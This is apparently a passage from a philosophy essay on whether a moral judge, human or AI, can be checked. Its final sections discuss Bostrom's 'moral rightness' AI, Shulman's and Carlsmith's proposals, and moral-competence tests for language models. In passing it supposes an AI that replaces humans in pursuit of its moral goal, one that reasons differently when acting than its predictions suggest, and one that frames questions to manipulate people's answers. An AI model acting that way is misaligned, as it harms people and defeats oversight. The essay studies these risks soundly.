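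James Lenman takes the accusation of smugness more literally in *Gibbardian Humility* (2014). He thinks we can make the problem manageable by considering what is wrong with smug people and what part humility should play in our lives. This seems right about smugness, since a person can listen to critics, remember past mistakes and be slow to condemn others, whatever theory of moral error she accepts. But it does not explain how the judge can *think* that her most stable belief may be false, which a realist can think without difficulty.

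So the quasi-realist's distinction between what everyone endorses and what is correct may be harder to keep than it first appears. If everyone else who reflected thought that a pig's pain did not matter, the judge could say that they were all wrong. But if she would agree with them after every real improvement to her own outlook, it is hard to see what she could mean, on Blackburn's account, by saying that she and they might all be wrong.

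### Which moral concepts to live by

Even if realists are right and the judge has somehow verified that animal suffering matters, there may still be a question about whether to think in terms of what matters at all. Dasgupta (2025), in *Objectivity as a Normative Notion (Twice Over)*, gives a reason to think so by distinguishing two ways a judgement can depend on the people who make it.

The more familiar way for a judgement to depend on people's points of view is for its truth to depend on them. Whether asparagus is tasty depends on who is eating it. By contrast, whether a striker in a football match is offside depends only on where the players are, so a judgement about it can be true regardless of anyone's point of view. Yet people invented the offside rule, and they have changed it. Roughly speaking, a player in 1866 needed three opponents between himself and the goal line, and a player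 now needs two. Referees use the newer concept because people enjoy the resulting game more. Dasgupta imagines someone naive enough to think that the players of 1866 had got the rule *wrong*, as an outdated physical theory might be wrong.

Dasgupta therefore distinguishes whether a judgement is true from whether it uses the right concepts. He imagines geologists who classify stones as "gremeralds", which are emeralds if first observed before 2050 and sapphires otherwise. They call things "grue" that are green if first observed before 2050 and blue otherwise. Their report that all gremeralds are grue is true, but they seem to be studying the wrong properties. Dasgupta thinks a judgement is fully objective only if neither its truth nor the fitness of its concepts depends on a point of view. "Electrons are negatively charged" may be fully objective, if the world itself is divided into electrons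 and other things. "The striker is offside" is not, because the fitness of its concepts depends on a point of view, even though its truth does not.

The same distinction raises a problem for ethics. A community might praise, blame and plan by what "counts", as we do by what "matters", but their word applies only to the suffering of creatures that can make promises. It may be an objective fact that a pig's pain matters, and also an objective fact that it does not count. We could agree with them about both facts and still treat pigs very differently. The judge could verify that a pig's pain matters and still not know whether to live by what matters or by what counts.

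She will want to say that people *ought* to live by what matters. But, as in Clarke-Doane's objection to Williamson, the other community may have its own counterpart of "ought". Eklund (2026) also discusses this possibility in *Expressivism and Alternative Normative Concepts*. Golub explains in *Quasi-naturalism and the Problem of Alternative Normative Concepts* that this is a problem for realists who hope to show that reality itself favours our ways of valuing, because the other community can match any claim these realists make with a parallel one of its own.

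Realists could deny that such a community is possible. If any word that plays the practical role of "matters" must refer to the same property, then the imagined people are talking about what matters and are wrong about pigs. Many people's intuitions about Moral Twin Earth suggest this, but it requires a theory of reference on which a word's role in guiding action determines what it refers to.

Alternatively, realists could say that "matters" fits the world's own divisions, as "electron" may, while "counts" is more like "gremerald". Dasgupta argues that this raises the same problem, because the idea of the right concepts is itself normative and cannot be reduced to any natural fact. A philosopher who believes in irreducible normative facts can accept this and add that one such fact is that people should think in terms of what matters. Dasgupta does not believe in such facts, so he concludes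 that nothing, including physics, is fully objective.

The problem about the two communities does not depend on his conclusion about physics, which many people will take as a reason to look for a mistake in the argument. Someone can be certain that the world is divided into electrons and other things and still not know whether it is also divided into what matters and what does not.

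## How a moral judge could be checked

If a weather app predicts rain within half an hour, its users can check the forecast by going outside, without knowing any meteorology. Checking whether a moral judge applies the word "wrong" correctly is harder, as the philosopher Sarah McGrath explains in *Sarah McGrath*, an episode of Pierson and Gibert's bioethics podcast. Peter Singer, a utilitarian, and Christine Korsgaard, a Kantian, disagree on many moral questions. We could test which of them is more reliable by seeing who is right more often, but we would have to use our own moral judgement to tell, so the test would not be independent.

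### Why does it seem odd to defer about morality?

In *Skepticism about Moral Expertise as a Puzzle for Moral Realism* (2011), McGrath used people's attitude to moral experts to raise a puzzle for realists. *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* sets it out as an argument:

1. If moral realism is true, there are moral experts.
2. If there are moral experts, deferring to them should not seem suspicious.
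3. Deferring to someone about morality does seem suspicious.
4. So moral realism is false.

The second premise relies on a comparison with other subjects. If a man turns left because his wife has a better sense of direction, nobody is surprised. But suppose eating meat seems fine to him, and he becomes a vegetarian only because his wife tells him it is wrong. This seems odd, and it is hard to see why it should if there are moral facts that she is better at detecting.

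The puzzle concerns only what McGrath calls pure deference, in which both people know the same non-moral facts and neither is tired or biased. It isn't odd for a student to believe a history professor about which Nazi was the worst, since the professor knows more about what each of them did. It also isn't odd for a teacher who is furious with a disruptive student to ask a colleague what grade the student's essay deserves.

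McGrath is a realist herself, so she looked for a reply to the argument. She suggested that we want people to do the right thing for the reasons that make it right, and the husband doesn't know those reasons. *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* objects that deferring would seem just as suspicious if a neurosurgeon were about to erase all memory of the decision, leaving the person without understanding whether they deferred or not. The paper argues instead that it is unreasonable to ignore your own opinion completely in favour of an epistemic peer's. A peer is someone as well placed as you to answer the question, because they know the same facts and are equally intelligent, thoughtful and unbiased. This may defend realism against the argument, because there could still be moral experts outside such cases, but it does not help anyone find them.

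Sliwa doubts that the problem with deferring to others on moral questions is specific to morality. Suppose you own a painting that some experts attribute to Monet and others call a fake. You can't settle the matter by asking one of them, because another would have told you the opposite. Asking a friend whether it is wrong to eat meat has the same drawback. Deference can be sensible where there is no controversy. In one of Sliwa's examples, Ron is angry enough to kill a woman but is not sure whether it would be wrong, so he asks his rabbi. He is right to ask, though it is alarming that he needs to.

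It is not clear that the puzzle is easier for anti-realists. Korsgaard thinks anyone who acts for reasons is committed to the same morality, so she should expect some people to be better than others at working out what it requires. McGrath once exempted Korsgaard from the puzzle but makes this point herself in the interview. She also argues that even if expressivism were true, it would not explain why people find the husband odd, because ordinary people do not think moral claims are like cheering for a team. This argument is weaker, because most of Pölzler and Wright's participants gave anti-realist answers. Many people may find the husband odd because they think there is nothing for his wife to be an expert about.

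The puzzle is therefore a weak argument against realism. But if Sliwa is right about controversy, we can confidently score a judge's verdicts only on questions about which careful people agree, and a judge who merely repeated their opinions would get full marks on those.

### Evidence without a score

In an earlier article (2008), McGrath wrote that to identify moral experts we would need an "independent check, one not itself subject to significant controversy". She concluded that on disputed questions people have no more reason to suspect their opponents of error than themselves. Sherman (2014), in *Moral Disagreement and Epistemic Advantages*, points out that anyone who treats everybody as equally reliable will often have to side with the majority. For example, he tentatively thinks that human cloning is not inherently wrong. If he treated everybody as equally reliable, he would have to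 become highly confident that it is wrong, because a large majority of Americans in a Gallup poll thought so.

Sherman thinks that we can sometimes discount a judge without a score. Nathan King pointed out that the abolitionists had good reason to think that money from the slave trade was distorting their opponents' moral views, and McGrath accepted this. Nobody has checked independently that money distorts *moral* judgement, but we know that it distorts other kinds. We can also discount people whose verdicts depend on false beliefs, such as the racist theories that slave owners relied on. Both methods tell us only whom to trust less, and neither gives us a reason to discount Gibbard's coherent Caligula, who has all his facts right and has not been bribed.

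Track records may provide more positive evidence. McGrath suggests that if you and I have often disagreed about moral questions, and I have usually come to agree with you after thinking it over, I may reasonably expect you to be right about the questions we still disagree about. On a larger scale, one could look for people who were ahead of their time, such as Jeremy Bentham on animals and John Stuart Mill on women. Both were utilitarians, and McGrath agrees that this counts somewhat in favour of utilitarianism, although one would have to compare the records of Kantians and others.

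But a judge who was merely good at predicting where opinion was heading would have the same record. A department store buyer may know every year which colours people will want next spring without detecting which colours are objectively best. Bentham's record counts as evidence that he saw the truth only if we assume that opinion about animals has been moving towards it.

McGrath mentions another kind of feedback, that unrest in a society is evidence that the society is unjust. People can observe unrest without agreeing about justice. However, unrest shows only that people are discontented, and privileged people can be discontented when they lose an unfair advantage. Unrest also wouldn't help with some moral questions, such as how we should treat pigs, because animals don't take part in it.

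Nguyen's *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers* explains why other subjects are easier to check. Most of us cannot tell good particle physics from nonsense, but nuclear engineers rely on particle physics, and anyone can see whether a reactor works. Nguyen calls a subject a cognitive island if outsiders cannot recognise success in it and it has no such links to subjects where they can. Nguyen thinks morality is a likely example, though naturalists who believe that injustice explains revolutions would disagree.

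On a cognitive island, people have to use their own judgement to choose experts. Nguyen gives the example of a member of the Ku Klux Klan, who will probably choose a moral adviser with similar opinions and become worse by listening to him. Nguyen calls this a runaway echo chamber. It can trap people who are neither lazy nor dishonest, because their flawed judgement leads them to trust people who reinforce the flaws.

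### Recognising an expert without knowing the right theory

If we can't score a judge's verdicts, we might look at how the judge reaches them. Singer once proposed that moral experts reason logically, understand moral concepts, know the main ethical theories, have the relevant facts and have time to think. McGrath objects that undergraduates who paid attention in an introductory course would meet these criteria. Many philosophy professors also meet them but contradict each other, so some of them must be wrong.

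In *Future Selves and Present Moral Philosophers*, Lohmar (2021) is more optimistic about such criteria. If you were deciding how much to give to charity, you might spend several weeks gathering information, thinking about similar cases, looking for signs of bias and talking to people you respect. You would do this because you expected your final judgement to be more accurate than your first reaction. Moral philosophers prepare in the same way for much longer, and their colleagues criticise the results. Lohmar concludes that moral philosophers are significantly more reliable about morality than the average person.

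Lohmar also assumes that ordinary people do better than chance on moral questions. Someone who accepts Street's evolutionary argument will say that if moral facts are objective, we have no right to assume this. Careful preparation might then only make people more consistent in their mistakes. Most philosophers apparently share at least some of Lohmar's optimism. *An Empirical Perspective on Moral Expertise* reports a survey of 4087 philosophers in 96 countries. The vast majority thought that moral expertise exists and that philosophical training contributes to it, but they disagreed about what philosophers' moral expertise consists in.

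In *Why Moral Expertise Needs Moral Theory*, Cholbi (2018) argues that moral expertise consists at least partly in knowing the correct moral theory. On this view, if utilitarianism is correct, for example, moral experts accept it and use it to support their advice. Dien Ho had argued that experts do not need to know which theory is true, because quantum mechanics and general relativity are incompatible and nobody concludes that there are no expert physicists.

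Cholbi replies that physicists can leave such a question open because they agree about the observations and can accept a theory for its predictions. In ethics, verdicts about cases play the role of observations, but people usually consult a moral expert because they are unsure which verdict to give. A moral theory should also explain why its verdicts are true. If utilitarianism implies that a doctor may sometimes hasten a dying patient's death at her request, it also supplies the reason, which concerns the patient's welfare.

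If Cholbi is right, someone who does not know the correct theory cannot directly check whether a judge knows it. They can still check whether the judge is consistent, can explain why she treats similar cases differently and can answer simple objections. Cholbi admits that supporters of rival theories may do equally well on these tests. The tests might expose a fraud, but Singer and Korsgaard would both pass. *How moral philosophers can help society* proposes a role for philosophers that requires only these skills. They may have no special ability to reach true moral beliefs, but they can work out what each theory implies so that other people can decide which to believe.

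Cholbi's requirement may be too strict. Smithies's witness to a murder knows that it was wrong without having a theory, and a good judge might know right from wrong this way in every case. But she would then be even harder to check. Cholbi discusses experts who agree with Jonathan Dancy that there are no defensible moral principles. Such an expert could not support her advice about one case by citing a principle that also covers others, so someone who did not already share her judgement would have little reason to trust it.

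### What agreement does to the odds

We can state the difficulty more exactly with probabilities. Let T be the hypothesis that the judge's verdicts track objective moral facts. Let U be the rival hypothesis that there are no such facts and that her verdicts reflect the upbringing she shares with the people around her. If E is some piece of evidence, Bayes' theorem gives

P(T | E) / P(U | E) = P(T) / P(U) × P(E | T) / P(E | U).

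The new odds of T against U are the old odds multiplied by how many times more probable the evidence is if T is true than if U is true. The numbers below are illustrative.

Suppose the judge condemns torture, theft and the guard. If she tracks moral facts, the probability of these verdicts is, say, 0.95. But it is also 0.95 if she simply absorbed what her parents and teachers thought. The old odds are multiplied by 0.95 / 0.95 = 1, so her verdicts don't change them, and a thousand more verdicts of this kind wouldn't either.

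Suppose that several communities begin with very different values, have no contact with each other, and reach the same moral conclusions by reasoning. Suppose this convergence has a probability of 0.6 if people can track moral facts and 0.2 if they only develop what they were brought up to believe. Observing it would then triple the odds in favour of tracking. Someone who thought the two hypotheses equally likely should become 75% confident of tracking, and someone who began at 20% should rise to about 43%. If the communities failed to converge, the odds would be multiplied by 0.4 / 0.8, which halves them.

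The result depends heavily on the 0.2, and convergence could easily have other causes. People everywhere raise children, share food and need to be safe from their neighbours, so groups without rules about these things tend not to last. If such pressures have a 0.6 probability of producing the same conclusions, convergence is no evidence of tracking. If we think the pressures are equally likely to be this strong or absent, the probability of convergence without moral facts is 0.4, halfway between 0.6 and 0.2, and the odds rise by only half.

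What the communities agree about therefore matters. Any lasting group needs a rule against stealing from its members, but it can last without caring about pigs, which can't return a favour or take revenge. Agreement about pigs would be better evidence that the communities are tracking moral facts, unless sympathy explained it.

Korsgaard's theory predicts convergence at least as strongly as realism does. Even the most impressive convergence might therefore be good evidence against the view that morality is only a product of upbringing, without being any evidence that moral facts are objective.

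### An AI that does what is right, if anything is

Some writers on artificial intelligence have considered what to do with a moral judge that nobody can check. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom discussed giving a very intelligent AI the goal of doing whatever is morally right, a proposal he called moral rightness. Its builders would not need to know what is right, because the AI could work it out better than they could. Bostrom suggested that if the AI found it likely enough that no suitable moral truths hold for everyone, it would shut itself down or carry out humanity's coherent extrapolated volition. That term, from Eliezer Yudkowsky, means roughly what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished they were.

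To know whether to use the fallback, the AI has to answer the question that somebody put to the judge, and being good at moral verdicts would not be enough for that. Suppose two AIs give the same verdict on the guard and on every other case their builders can think of. One is a minimalist about truth. It infers from the wrongness of torture that there are moral facts, so it never uses the fallback. The other thinks Bostrom's condition requires facts that do not depend on anyone's attitudes. It finds no good evidence of any, so it uses the fallback and sets out to do what people would want.

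These AIs could act very differently. Bostrom worried that if the right thing to do were to produce as much pleasure as possible, an AI that did it might replace human beings with something that produces pleasure more efficiently. But the builders could not have found out which AI they had by testing its verdicts on ordinary cases.

### Choosing an AI's methods by their results elsewhere

In *Can AI do philosophy?*, a guest essay for the research organisation Forethought, the pseudonymous writer Bentham's Bulldog estimates a roughly 60% chance that people could in principle build AIs that discover the right answers to important moral questions. The essay considers several ways to do this when people can't verify the answers.

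The plan that the essay finds most promising comes from the researcher Carl Shulman. Developers would build many superintelligent AIs with different "epistemic constitutions", or general approaches to forming beliefs. Some AIs might put more weight on intuitions, others on simplicity, and they might differ about how to generalise from what people can observe to what they can't. The developers would then:

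1. give all the AIs questions with checkable answers, for example in mathematics, physics and forecasting
2. find out which constitutions do best
3. ask the AIs with those constitutions about ethics and other subjects in which nobody can check the answers
4. trust what they say.

This resembles trusting particle physics because reactors work, except that the link is a method of reasoning rather than a result. The plan would at least eliminate methods that fail wherever we can test them. But a method can suit one subject and not another. If the AIs with the strongest preference for simple theories do best at physics, that may be because the physical world is simple, which doesn't show whether morality is simple too. An AI that followed the winning method might adopt a single moral principle, such as maximising happiness, for a reason unrelated to ethics.

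Bentham's Bulldog also concedes that reasoning well may not be enough, because an AI may need the right moral intuitions to start from. Two AIs could agree on every checkable question and still disagree about pigs. Bentham's Bulldog replies that superintelligent AIs would probably be free of some common human biases, such as neglecting the scale of a problem because we cannot picture it. This would help with errors we already recognise.

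Another of the essay's proposals is based on the observation that people can recognise better philosophy than they can produce. Human philosophers would grade AIs on the quality of their reasoning, whether or not they agreed with the conclusions. The AIs that did well would grade the next generation, and so on. If morality is a cognitive island, Nguyen's trap is a danger at every stage. If the philosophers mistake one of their own prejudices for good sense, they will tend to give higher marks to AIs that share it, and those AIs will choose their successors in the same way.

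The essay recommends checking whether different AIs agree, because we should expect them to converge if they are finding the truth. But we also have to ask how likely they would be to converge if they were not. The essay also says that AIs will probably pick up many human intuitions from the human writing they are trained on, and that current models already agree that pointless intense pain is bad. Models trained on the same writing don't provide independent evidence, so their agreement about pain is much more like the judge's agreement with her parents than like the convergence of communities that never met.

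Bentham's Bulldog points out that checking an AI would be easier if moral truths depended on what people would value under ideal conditions, because what people would value is a factual question. But nobody can verify whether moral truths do depend on this. Anyone who used the easier check would already have rejected Step 4.

### Philosophy that people would endorse

Joe Carlsmith, who works at the AI company Anthropic but writes here for himself, has a different aim in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*. He wants AIs to do the sort of philosophy that humans would endorse on reflection, whether or not it is objectively correct. AIs will often have to apply concepts like honesty to situations no human has faced. There may be no objectively right way to do this, but people may still care a great deal that AIs do it in *our* way. His example is whether it is acceptable to use pigs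 in medical experiments. There might be several ways to extend our present moral practices to this case, and we might prefer one because it is ours, even if we can't describe it.

Carlsmith separates being able to do such philosophy from being disposed to do it. He expects that sufficiently advanced AIs will be able to, since they will understand human reasoning better than humans do. The harder problem is making sure they actually reason that way. An AI could predict perfectly what we would conclude about pigs, yet follow some other line of thought when it acts.

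On this account, an AI that echoed what people would endorse after reflection would be doing what Carlsmith wants. Success is therefore easier to define than for Bostrom's proposal, though people might still disagree after reflecting, and someone has to decide whose reflection counts. Carlsmith does not treat endorsement as evidence of truth. He notes that in ethics we never get the kind of feedback that forecasters eventually get. Observing which opinions people come to share does not settle whether those opinions are right.

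Even endorsement is hard to check when the judge is much cleverer than the people endorsing its judgments. Suppose an AI asks people whether some way of influencing them counts as manipulation. It may be able to predict that they will say yes if it describes the case one way and no if it describes it another way. Either description would influence their answer, and the AI can't tell whether that influence is acceptable without already knowing what counts as manipulation.

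### Tests of language models

Researchers have also begun to test the moral competence of language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. *A Roadmap for Evaluating Moral Competence in Large Language Models* (2026), by Julia Haas and colleagues at Google DeepMind, distinguishes moral performance, which is giving appropriate answers, from moral competence, which is giving them because of the morally relevant considerations. A model might perform well without being competent by imitating moral reasoning in its training data, which Haas and colleagues call the facsimile problem.

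Haas and colleagues propose tests that could expose such imitation. For example, researchers could ask a model about a man who donates sperm so that his son can have a child. This looks a little like incest but isn't, and a model that objects to it as incest has probably matched it to a more familiar case. Researchers can also change details that should or should not matter and see whether the model's answer changes accordingly. Haas and colleagues think the tests should allow for more than one acceptable answer, since people from different cultures use these models.

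Tests like these could distinguish a model that responds to reasons from one that repeats verdicts. Because people decide in advance which details should matter, the tests do not show whether the model's verdicts are true or only match people's judgments. A model that passed would be competent on the neutral reading, and not merely by repeating verdicts. An error theorist could design and mark the tests, and accept that a model had passed, while still denying that there are objective moral facts.

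*MoReBench* (2025), by Chiu and colleagues, scores models on their reasoning about a thousand moral dilemmas. Experts wrote more than 23,000 criteria for the scoring, such as considerations that a good answer should mention. Models' scores in mathematics, coding and science did not reliably predict their scores on these dilemmas. This result does not show that Shulman's plan, which relies on good methods carrying over from one subject to another, would fail, because the criteria reflect what the experts thought a good answer should contain. A model that excels at mathematics but does badly by those criteria may be a poor moral reasoner, or its answers may include something that the experts missed, and the score alone is not enough to distinguish the two.

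A test of whether models track moral facts would have to make agreement less likely if there were no such facts. For instance, developers could train several models separately on writings from societies with very different values, leave out everything later ages wrote about slavery or animals, and see whether the models reasoned their way to the same conclusions. Developers wouldn't need to know the right answers, because they would compare the models only with each other. But all the writings would come from human beings, who feel pain, love their children and depend on their neighbours. If the models agreed, we would still have to work out how much of the agreement came from these shared human experiences.
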